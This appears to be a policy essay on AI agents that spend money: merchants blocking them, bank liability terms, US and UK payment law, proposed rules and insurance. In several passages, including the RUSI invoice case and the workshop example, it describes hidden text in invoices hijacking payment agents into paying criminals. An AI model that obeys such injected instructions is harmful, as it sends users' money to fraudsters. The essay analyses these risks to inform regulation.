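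Open banking is a weaker precedent for delegated spending. Many open banking services only read account data, and customers normally approve each payment with their bank. In Britain, customers can also authorise future payments up to set limits, but regulators first required the largest banks to offer this only for transfers between a customer's own accounts. A mistake there usually leaves the money with its owner, whereas shopping agents pay strangers from the start.

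### Businesses that said no

Amazon's block on Muse, Meta's shopping agent, is the largest test so far of the claim that refusing agents is pointless. Amazon asked Meta to leave its store out of Muse, and Meta declined. Amazon blocked the agent in September 2026, and Muse now gets a pop-up saying that it isn't authorised to shop there, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Amazon complained that Muse captured customers' login details and didn't identify itself as an agent. Meta had said at launch that it kept passwords in secure storage that the AI model could not see.

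Safety may not be Amazon's only motive. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, describes the dispute as part of a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer. Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising last year, about a tenth of its revenue, and advertisers have little reason to pay if an agent goes straight to the product. Amazon also allows delegated spending through its own assistant, which since late 2025 has been able to buy a product automatically when the price falls to a level the customer has chosen.

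A security rule can easily benefit the company that imposes it. German banks once forbade customers to enter their PINs on rival payment services and defended the rule on security grounds. Germany's competition authority decided in 2016 that the rule broke competition law.

The block didn't stop Muse, which was the busiest agent on Forter's network two months later. But Amazon's refusal may still have prevented some agent payments rather than just moving them to other shops. A Muse user who wanted a lamp from Amazon might have sent the agent to another shop, or might have bought the lamp from Amazon without the agent. Nobody has published figures showing how often each happened.

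United Airlines has tried harder to stop customers from getting round its policy. United (2026), in *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents*, announced on November 11 that it would restrict unauthorised agents on its website and app, as well as those that book through travel agencies. It warned that agents could make unintended purchases or spend customers' air miles. It also gave a reason unrelated to money, which is that a person has to confirm at check-in that a passenger's bags contain no explosives. The policy is too new for anyone to know whether customers will do without an agent, choose another airline or share their passwords anyway. It covers only unauthorised agents, so United could still allow agents it approves.

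OpenAI's withdrawal of Instant Checkout in March 2026 differs because OpenAI gave commercial reasons. OpenAI said in *Powering product discovery in ChatGPT* that the first version had not been flexible enough and that merchants could use their own checkouts instead. According to Modern Retail's *Digital Marketing Redux* (2026), people involved said that the feature didn't drive sales and that merchants had decided to keep control of the transaction.

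At Walmart, some of those sales moved to a checkout that the retailer controlled. Walmart had offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout since November 2025. Albu (2026) reports in *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* that shoppers were about a third as likely to buy there as when they clicked through to Walmart's own site. Walmart then put its own assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT and planned to do the same in Google's Gemini, with customers completing the purchase in Walmart's system. There's no sign that the shopping moved somewhere less safe, which is what people who worry about displacement usually assume will happen.

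Instant Checkout also shows that many separate refusals can add up. Merchants had no formal agreement to stay out, but so few took part that OpenAI dropped its plan. The lesson may already be out of date, though, because Instant Checkout needed each merchant's cooperation and an agent that fills in checkout pages doesn't. *Why AI Agents Will Live or Die on Permission* (Webster, 2026) predicts that only the agents businesses invite in will last. Whether that happens depends largely on whether businesses can detect uninvited agents and whether courts let businesses turn them away.

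So far, these cases support only a modest version of the claim that agents will get money anyway. No single business has stopped agents from handling money, and OpenAI returned to payments within eight months. But none of the cases involved a whole industry or a government trying to stop agent payments, so they aren't evidence that such an attempt would fail.

### Predictions by the people building agents

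Many people who call agent payments inevitable work for companies that would profit from them. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) was written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It says that the spread of agents and new technical standards signals the "inevitable emergence of a new economic layer" in which agents trade with each other, and that the challenge is "not whether to create this ecosystem, but how to architect it". One of the two standards it cites as evidence is Google's, and Google announced its protocol for agent payments in the same month the paper came out.

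A sceptic could reasonably say that Google is predicting its own behaviour. The prediction might also help to make itself true. Suppose each of 100 retailers will pay to support agents only if it expects at least half of the others to do so. If they all expect agents to fail, none pays and agents have nowhere to shop, but if they all believe a confident forecast that agents are coming, they all pay and the forecast comes true. Its accuracy wouldn't show that the outcome had been unavoidable.

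The charge is only partly fair to Tomašev and colleagues. They describe an economy that agents will drift into "unless a change is made", and most of the paper is about what to change. Their main concern is **permeability**, meaning how easily trouble among agents can spread to the human economy. In the "flash crash" of 2010, for example, automated trading is thought to have helped cause a sudden collapse in US share prices. To contain such trouble, agents could trade in their own currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. Automated monitors could freeze suspicious payments and refer the hardest cases to people. Tomašev and colleagues recommend small trials first, such as letting agents manage a university campus's electricity. They say larger changes should go ahead only with the support of everyone affected, which suggests they think those changes can be prevented.

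They also say that permeability results from many people's choices, so no single actor controls it and changing it means solving a collective action problem. This supports the modest claim that one firm's refusal changes little. It also suggests that a joint refusal would be hard to coordinate, but that is a reason for governments to get involved and doesn't prove that they would fail.

A forecaster's financial interest doesn't make a forecast wrong. Denton, who sells no agents, also expects agents to be routinely given limited spending power, but the post's evidence is that Visa, Mastercard and PayPal have announced plans to provide it. Companies often fail to make their own forecasts come true. Instant Checkout, for example, attracted only a tiny fraction of the merchants OpenAI had expected. Announcements are much better evidence of what companies want to sell than of what shops and customers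 will accept.

### "Someone else will do it"

A regulator who writes rules for agent payments is usually responding to something other people have started. If the regulator refuses, the payments continue without rules. "They will do it anyway" is therefore a good reason for the regulator to act, and the regulator can do so without approving of the payments, just as a doctor can run a needle exchange without approving of heroin.

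A firm that starts the practice can't use the same excuse so easily. Suppose ten companies each release an agent that spends money without approval, and each says that the other nine would do it anyway. Each is right about the others, but only because they all reasoned the same way. Even when a company correctly predicts that others will do something wrong, that doesn't justify doing it too.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a harder case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist, opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, someone more enthusiastic will take the job. Accepting it might slow the research, so counting only the consequences seems to favour accepting. Williams thought this left out the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what other people do.

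AI companies can make George's argument by saying that a less careful rival would otherwise serve the same customers. Even if only consequences matter, the argument works only if the careful firm's product is substantially safer and draws most of its users from the rival, rather than from people who would have used neither. The argument is weakest for the first firm to enter a market, because it has no rival to take customers from and its launch may persuade others to follow.

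This reply is stronger from a company that entered the market late. Muse had been shopping for its users for about two months when OpenAI released ChatGPT Wallet. Some people may have chosen the wallet, which asks for approval every time, instead of giving Muse their passwords. But OpenAI had helped start the practice with Operator in January 2025, and nobody has shown how many of the wallet's users came from less careful products.

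A regulator that has the legal power to stop agents from holding private keys, and could realistically enforce a ban, also can't say it had no choice but to allow the practice. It has to argue that allowing it under rules is better than banning it. Regulators can help start a practice themselves, as European governments did by requiring banks to give other firms access to their customers' accounts. If officials order banks to accept AI agents before many customers have asked for them, they will be responsible for people starting to use agents, as well as for the rules.

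## What each position implies for payment rules

On November 24, 2026, the US bank Wells Fargo began treating an AI agent's transactions as the customer's own if the customer gave the agent a password or permission to pay. The customer therefore pays for the agent's mistakes, even when it misunderstands its instructions or goes beyond them. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reports an exception where consumer protection law requires otherwise, and a similar change at Citibank. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, notes that the large banks tightening their terms are also building their own AI assistants.

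No US regulator had written a rule about agents' mistakes, so the banks wrote one in their contracts. Anyone who proposes or opposes a rule for agent payments has to compare it with terms like these.

### Who pays under current law

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, protect consumers when someone takes money from their bank account without permission. A customer who promptly reports a stolen debit card loses at most $50. But customers lose most of this protection if they handed over the means of payment. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the law presumes that a transfer is authorised if the consumer gave an agent credentials, even if the agent did something the consumer never intended. A consumer who tells an agent to spend no more than $100 therefore has little claim against the bank if the agent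 spends more, unless the bank enforces the limit.

For credit cards, the test under Regulation Z is whether whoever used the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. Chargeflow (2026), which sells software for fighting chargebacks, says nobody has tested this wording on AI agents. It found no rule or guidance about such agents from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main US regulator in this area, as of November 2026.

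The law firm Goodwin considers disputes between users and their banks largely settled in the banks' favour. The Consumer Bankers Association thinks it is uncertain how the consumer rules apply to agents. Goodwin is probably right about an agent that makes a mistake. A hijacked agent is a harder case, because the official commentary on Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised if a thief obtained the customer's card or password by fraud. A thief who hijacks an agent by planting hidden text arguably gains the use of the password without ever obtaining it.

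Banks could also face unexpected losses because Regulation E makes them responsible for "incorrect" transfers as well as unauthorised ones, as Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), another law firm, points out. Applying that word to an agent that buys the wrong lamp seems a stretch, since it better fits a bank that sends $600 instead of $60. Banks also can't use a contract to avoid the 1978 Act, which voids any term that waives a consumer's rights under it. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers.

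British and EU law puts more weight on checking that the customer is present. Freshfields (2026) explains that payment firms must apply **strong customer authentication** when a user initiates an electronic payment. The customer has to pass two different kinds of check, such as a password and a fingerprint, and for an online payment the approval must match the exact amount and recipient. An agent that buys something while its owner is asleep can't supply the owner's fingerprint. Delegated spending therefore has to qualify for an exemption, such as the one for recipients the customer has already marked as trusted, or use an arrangement where the merchant collects the money under a mandate. The law firm Pinsent Masons expects new rules on consent because the present ones suit agents badly.

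British banks must refund unauthorised payments, and the customer usually loses no more than £35. Since October 2024, banks have also had to refund most victims of authorised push payment fraud, up to £85,000. A payment made by an AI agent might qualify for neither refund. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, from the British security think tank RUSI, describes a hypothetical very small business whose agent pays invoices below £1,000. A criminal emails an invoice with hidden text that gives new bank details, and the agent pays. The bank can argue that the owner authorised the payment, because people can consent to payments in advance. The owner can reply that permission to settle invoices doesn't cover following a criminal's instructions. If the bank wins, the fraud rules may not help either, because they apply when someone deceives "a consumer", and in this case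 the criminal deceived software.

| What happened | Who pays in the US | Who pays in the UK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A thief uses a stolen card number | The bank or the shop | The bank or the shop |
| Hidden text makes an agent pay a criminal | Unclear, but probably the user | Unclear; neither refund scheme clearly applies |
| An agent buys the wrong thing from an honest shop | The user, unless the shop accepts returns | The user, who can usually cancel within 14 days |

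The last row covers purchases that a user authorised but did not want. Fraud rules don't apply because there was no thief, and a chargeback will probably fail because the shop delivered what the agent ordered. The best remedy comes from consumer law rather than payment law. In Britain and the EU, people can cancel most online purchases of goods within 14 days without giving a reason, so the user could return the wrong lamp. That right excludes hotel rooms and flights for particular dates, so it wouldn't cover Wagman's holiday. US federal law has no general equivalent for online shopping.

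### What British officials have said

The FCA warned in December 2025 that banks' race to adopt agents created new risks for retail customers, according to Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). Three months later it promised to consider "whether change or development of regulation is needed to support agentic AI payments" (Payment Expert, 2026). In July, HM Treasury asked whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments needed updating. Its consultation closed on October 6.

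*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI that the FCA commissioned, found the overall framework sound. It also found that 26% of people trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, though few understood that the usual routes to compensation would not apply. Within three to six months of the study, the FCA will review which activities it regulates, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*.

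These statements give some support to the worry that people stop asking whether agents should have money and ask only how. The Treasury asks how regulation should adapt "to support agentic payments". Mills writes that the question is "no longer whether to allow AI", because even sceptics thought nobody could switch it off. That may be true of AI in general, but it doesn't follow that nobody could stop agents from holding private keys. Mills adds that full autonomy seems unlikely to suit current regulation or British public opinion, so whether agents should have money isn't entirely settled.

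### Six possible rules

The six rules below run from strictest to loosest, but the order is approximate because an ordinary shopper would notice an approval requirement far more than a ban on cryptocurrency. A government could combine several of the rules.

The strictest rule would ban custody, so that no agent could hold a private key or a reusable password. Supporters have to believe that custody causes losses that other arrangements would prevent, and that a ban would work tolerably well even though people can run agents on their own computers. They needn't think that shopping agents are reckless. The disruption would depend on the ban's wording. A ban on private keys would inconvenience some crypto developers, who could switch to programmable wallets. A ban on passwords might shut down Muse, the busiest shopping agent, unless regulators accepted Meta's assurance that its model can't see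 the passwords Meta stores.

Some financial firms already restrict or ban AI agents' access to customer accounts. *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts* (Faridi, 2026) reports that Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, thought unrestricted access too dangerous for customers and the bank. *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley has banned all third-party access. Schwab's chief executive said the firm had blocked few agents because few people used them for their finances. A ban would therefore disrupt little in banking now, but much more once millions of people relied on agents. Defenders of giving agents money would answer that the few people who still use them are determined, and that a ban would push them towards wallets nobody supervises.

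Banning only **cryptocurrency** makes sense if Marino and Juels are right that blockchains create harms that dollars do not. A ban would end the tiny automatic payments that x402 makes possible. The British government instead proposes a single set of regulated activities for payments in ordinary money and in tokens such as stablecoins, and asks how the rules should adapt to smart contracts. In the United States, the CFPB proposed in January 2025 to apply Regulation E to some new payment methods, arguing that Congress had written the 1978 Act broadly enough to cover them. It later withdrew the proposal.

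The danger of paying in cryptocurrency is that nobody can undo the payment, and wire transfers have the same problem. Instead of banning cryptocurrency, legislators could let agents pay only where somebody can stop or reverse the payment for, say, 24 hours. That would be more consistent, but it would exclude instant bank transfers as well as bitcoin.

A rule requiring **approval of every purchase** appeals to people who think that users will catch enough mistakes and that delegation would save them little. Defenders of agent spending can object, as Wagman does, that it only speeds up checkout, and critics can point out that most of the Claude Code testers missed a dangerous command. Some frauds also look legitimate on the screen. After the British shoe company Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, criminals built copies of its website, and RUSI reports that ChatGPT included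 some of them in its answers to shoppers. A customer asked to approve a pair of shoes from a familiar brand would have had little reason to refuse.

Under **legal limits on delegated spending**, a statute might let an agent spend up to $100 a day without asking. Supporters have to accept that this does less harm than the alternatives, and that it won't attract so many users that the total harm is just as great. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would address part of this. According to Fortune, it describes agents whose authority is documented, limited and revocable, and would generally require them to keep real-time records. It would not expressly require records that connect the user's instruction with the shop's order and the payment. The UK Treasury is considering a right for licensed firms to lodge a mandate with a customer's bank for a series of payments,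 which agents could presumably use too.

A single legal limit would suit hardly anyone. A limit of $100 a day would be a nuisance to a business, but it would still let a household lose $3,000 in a month, which could ruin it. Critics could add that a limit set by Parliament or Congress would be a much more persuasive endorsement of giving agents money than a setting in an app.

**Registration** of agents and wallets, which Hadfield and Denton support in different forms, matters most if the worst harms come from agents nobody can trace. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, explores also requiring agents with no accountable owner to hold money a court could seize. The threat of seizure is limited by the sum held, because an agent with $1,000 loses no more by causing $1 million of damage than by causing $1,000. But setting the requirement too high would drive agents elsewhere, and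 an agent would usually have to earn the money outside the system before it could join.

Pearson accepts that registration would mostly catch agents that were fairly law-abiding already. It might still hinder the others if cloud companies refused to run unregistered agents, since every agent needs computing power. Officials would also have to decide what counts as one agent. The same program can call several models, so one company might have a single agent or fifty, depending on the definition.

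The loosest option is **no special rules**. In *Your money, their agent*, KPMG advises firms to "build as if existing rules apply, because they do", though it expects agents to strain those rules. Supporters have to believe that courts can adapt old law to agents better than legislators can write new law. Users would bear most losses until somebody sued and won. Defenders of agent payments may dislike that as much as critics do, because customers who can't tell whether they would get a refund may stay away.

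### Making someone liable

Critics can support strict liability because a company that pays for its agent's mistakes has a reason to release agents more cautiously. Defenders can support the same law because it gives people the confidence to use agents. The CBA credits the 1978 Act with persuading consumers to move many of their payments to electronic systems. If it is right, liability rules can make a practice more common as well as safer. A rule that only moved losses from users to companies would prevent no harm, so by the break-even formula, any growth in use would increase total harm. To avoid that, the rule also has to make companies build better agents.

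Wagman proposes three layers of rules. Mandates would record what the user wants, which trade-offs they accept and how much they will spend. A liability framework would settle in advance who pays when an agent stays within its budget but ignores the mandate. Wagman suggests that this should be whoever could have prevented the loss most cheaply. A duty of loyalty would make consumer agents serve their users and disclose payments from merchants, much as brokers and financial advisers must.

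Suppose bad purchases cost each user $10 a year. The agent's developer could prevent half of them by spending $1 per user on better checks, while users could prevent half only by studying order details for an hour a year. If the developer has to refund bad purchases, it will spend $1 to save $5. If users bear the losses, it will pay for the checks only if enough users notice the difference and would switch to a better agent.

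Wagman's precedent is the introduction of chip cards. From October 2015, US card networks put the cost of counterfeit-card fraud on the shop if the bank had issued a chip card and the shop had no chip reader. Visa reported that by March 2019 this fraud had fallen 87% at shops that had upgraded. Criminals moved to online fraud, where the chip offered no protection, so total fraud fell by much less.

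The chip rule worked well partly because everyone could see who had installed the reader. Agents have no equivalent device. If an agent books a flight for the wrong date, the cause might be a vague instruction, a model that misread it, or misleading terms from the airline. The precedent fits enforced limits better than judgement. A law could make a shop pay if it accepted an order without checking a mandate that would have shown the order was too expensive. It would be harder to decide in law who should have known that a family wanted a hotel near the beach.

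Evidence is also a problem, because a bank may be able to see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Mastercard is preparing for this. Its president, Ed McLaughlin, tells Umoh in *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?* that the network needs to identify which agent is buying, who permitted it and what it may buy, and that people should be able to say no. Records of these details would help to settle a dispute, but they don't determine who pays. McLaughlin also expects, and Mastercard hopes, that agent shopping will go from scepticism to routine, as online shopping did.

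Companies are unlikely to agree among themselves on who is liable. Wagman says that "every party at the table would prefer the loss to land somewhere else". Banks have changed their terms to put losses on customers, and the chief executive of PNC, a large US bank, wants AI developers to pay.

### Bonds and insurance

Builders often post a bond that pays the customer if they fail to finish the job. The Agentic Risk Standard, which researchers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind and other organisations published in April 2026, applies similar ideas to agents. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes its three parts. An escrow account holds the agent's fee until it delivers the work. A company whose agent needs access to a customer's money first puts up collateral. An underwriter may also charge a premium and promise to reimburse the customer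 if the agent fails.

Suppose a customer asks an agent to change $10,000 into Canadian dollars, and agents lose the whole sum once in every 1,000 such jobs. The underwriter needs a premium of at least $10 to break even, or $100 if agents lose the money once in every 100 jobs. Nobody has published the true rate, so the underwriter would be guessing, and the researchers accept that pricing the risk will be the hard part. An underwriter that assumed that agents fail independently could also go bankrupt if a shared fault hit every agent on the same day.

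Users now keep agents to low-risk tasks, and the researchers hope that guarantees will lead people to delegate more. Critics would object to that increase in delegation. Whether they are right depends on what insurers do besides paying claims, which is the subject of *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). An insurer can charge careful customers less, make customers pay part of each loss, inspect them, or refuse to cover them. Insurance reduces harm if these measures prevent more harm than customers cause by being less careful once insured.

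Trout finds much less potential for this with small risks and with accidents caused by a company's products, because the company already risks losing customers. Insurance against an agent buying the wrong lamp would therefore probably just spread the cost. A fault that emptied a million users' accounts would be a large risk, but still a product accident. The case for insurance is strongest for a rare disaster that hurts people who aren't the company's customers, such as a much larger version of Marino and Juels's pyramid scheme. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company didn't fund the research.

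Britain's refund rules provide some evidence on whether compensation makes people careless. In the nine months from October 2024, when refunds for authorised push payment fraud became mandatory, people made 126,000 claims, about 15% fewer than in the same months a year earlier, according to a joint response by the Financial Conduct Authority and the Payment Systems Regulator. A large increase in carelessness should have pushed claims up. A smaller increase could be hidden because the sending and receiving banks share the cost of refunds, which gives them a reason to stop more fraud. But if the banks' efforts more than offset any added carelessness, customers were still better off.

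### Governing without seeming to approve

The five normalisation claims suggest some further rules, each meant to reduce losses without encouraging people to think that agent payments are safe.

To prevent limit creep, a law could allow a higher limit only after companies had published data showing low losses. For example, the limit might rise from $100 to $200 a day after 30,000 purchases with losses below 10 cents per $100. This would stop a company from raising limits merely because nothing terrible had happened. But the data would cover losses only at the old limit, and companies would want to leave out purchases that users authorised but didn't want. Publishing a low loss rate might also strengthen the impression of official approval.

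**Expiry dates** would also slow limit creep. A user's permission might lapse after 90 days, and the law allowing delegated spending might lapse after three years, so legislators would have to debate it again. Both renewals can become formalities, but a renewal annoying enough to make people think may not last. British open banking once required customers to prove their identity to their bank every 90 days to let an app keep reading their account. Many gave up on their apps, and in 2022 the FCA replaced the rule with a simpler confirmation in the app.

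**Incident reports** address the normalisation of deviance, as long as they include failures that did no harm. The law firm Linklaters notes that the FCA has finalised rules requiring payment firms to report operational incidents and their arrangements with outside suppliers. Rules like these are meant for serious disruptions, so they probably wouldn't cover an agent that sometimes pays a $40 invoice twice. They also don't cover AI developers that the FCA doesn't regulate. Reporting every small mistake could give officials more reports than they can review, so a regulator might ask for a random sample of small failures and a full report on any loss above $10,000.

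If access were **switched off by default**, a company couldn't turn approved purchases into delegated spending just by updating its app. Defaults can strongly affect what people do. In 2001 Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found that 86% of new employees at a US company joined its pension plan when enrolment was automatic, compared with 49% of earlier recruits who had to sign up. Inertia could likewise lead people to leave agent payments off. But it mainly affects people who don't care much either way, and an app can prompt them every day until they turn the feature on.

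Independent testing most directly addresses the concern that spending limits make the practice seem acceptable, because a tester that doesn't sell agents has less reason to exaggerate what a safeguard does. But an independent tester's badge may reassure people even more than a company's own promise. The tester could reduce this problem by publishing a result such as "sent 3 of 1,000 test payments to a thief" instead of awarding a pass. It would have to repeat the test whenever the developer changed the model, and somebody other than the developer should probably choose the tester.

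None of these rules does much about risk compensation. Users who feel protected will take more care if they have to pay part of each loss, such as the first $20, so anyone who worries about carelessness has a reason to prefer partial refunds to full ones.

### A workshop and its invoices

In this invented example, a furniture workshop in England with eight employees pays 60 supplier invoices a month, averaging £400 each. Five are for more than £1,000. The owner spends five minutes on each payment, or five hours a month, and wants an agent to take over. Approving a payment the agent has prepared would take one minute.

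| Rule | What it means for the workshop | Owner's time per month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No custody | The agent can't hold the bank password, but can prepare payments or use a mandate at the bank | 5 minutes to 1 hour |
| No cryptocurrency | Nothing changes, because suppliers want bank transfers | No effect |
| Approval of every payment | The owner confirms all 60 | 1 hour |
| Delegation up to £1,000, to verified accounts | The owner confirms the five large invoices | 5 minutes |
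| Registration | The workshop is on record as responsible for the agent | One form, then no effect |
| No special rules | The bank's terms decide | 5 minutes, or 5 hours if the bank blocks agents |

Cutting the owner's work from five hours a month to one provides most of the benefit and requires no delegation. Delegation saves another 55 minutes a month, or 11 hours a year, which is worth £440 if the owner's time is worth £40 an hour. One forged invoice for £990 every two years would cost more than that, at £495 a year.

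Suppose a criminal sends the agent an invoice with hidden text and new bank details. Approval stops the payment only if the owner notices the unfamiliar account number. Neither registration nor a ban on cryptocurrency stops it. Delegation limited to verified accounts stops it reliably, provided the agent can't edit the list of accounts and the owner phones suppliers before changing it. Delegation is therefore safer than approval against this fraud, even though it is the looser rule. It would be hard to call the owner reckless for using it, although the agent could still pay a genuine supplier twice or pay for timber that never arrived.

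If the payment did go through, the owner's position would depend on the country. An American workshop couldn't rely on Regulation E, which covers accounts mainly for personal, family or household use (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2025). Under state commercial law, which would apply instead, a bank that followed a reasonable security procedure can generally leave the loss with the business, and an agent using the workshop's own login would pass most procedures. The owner might sue the developer. Gamma Law, whose analysis PYMNTS summarises, expects courts to consider who controlled the agent and what safeguards they used, and warns that "broad instructions create broad exposure". Written limits and a record of approvals would therefore help the workshop in court as well as at the bank.

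The English workshop can at least argue for a refund, because the fraud rules protect businesses with fewer than ten employees and a small enough turnover. If it hired two more people, it would lose that protection, even if its agent and invoices stayed the same.
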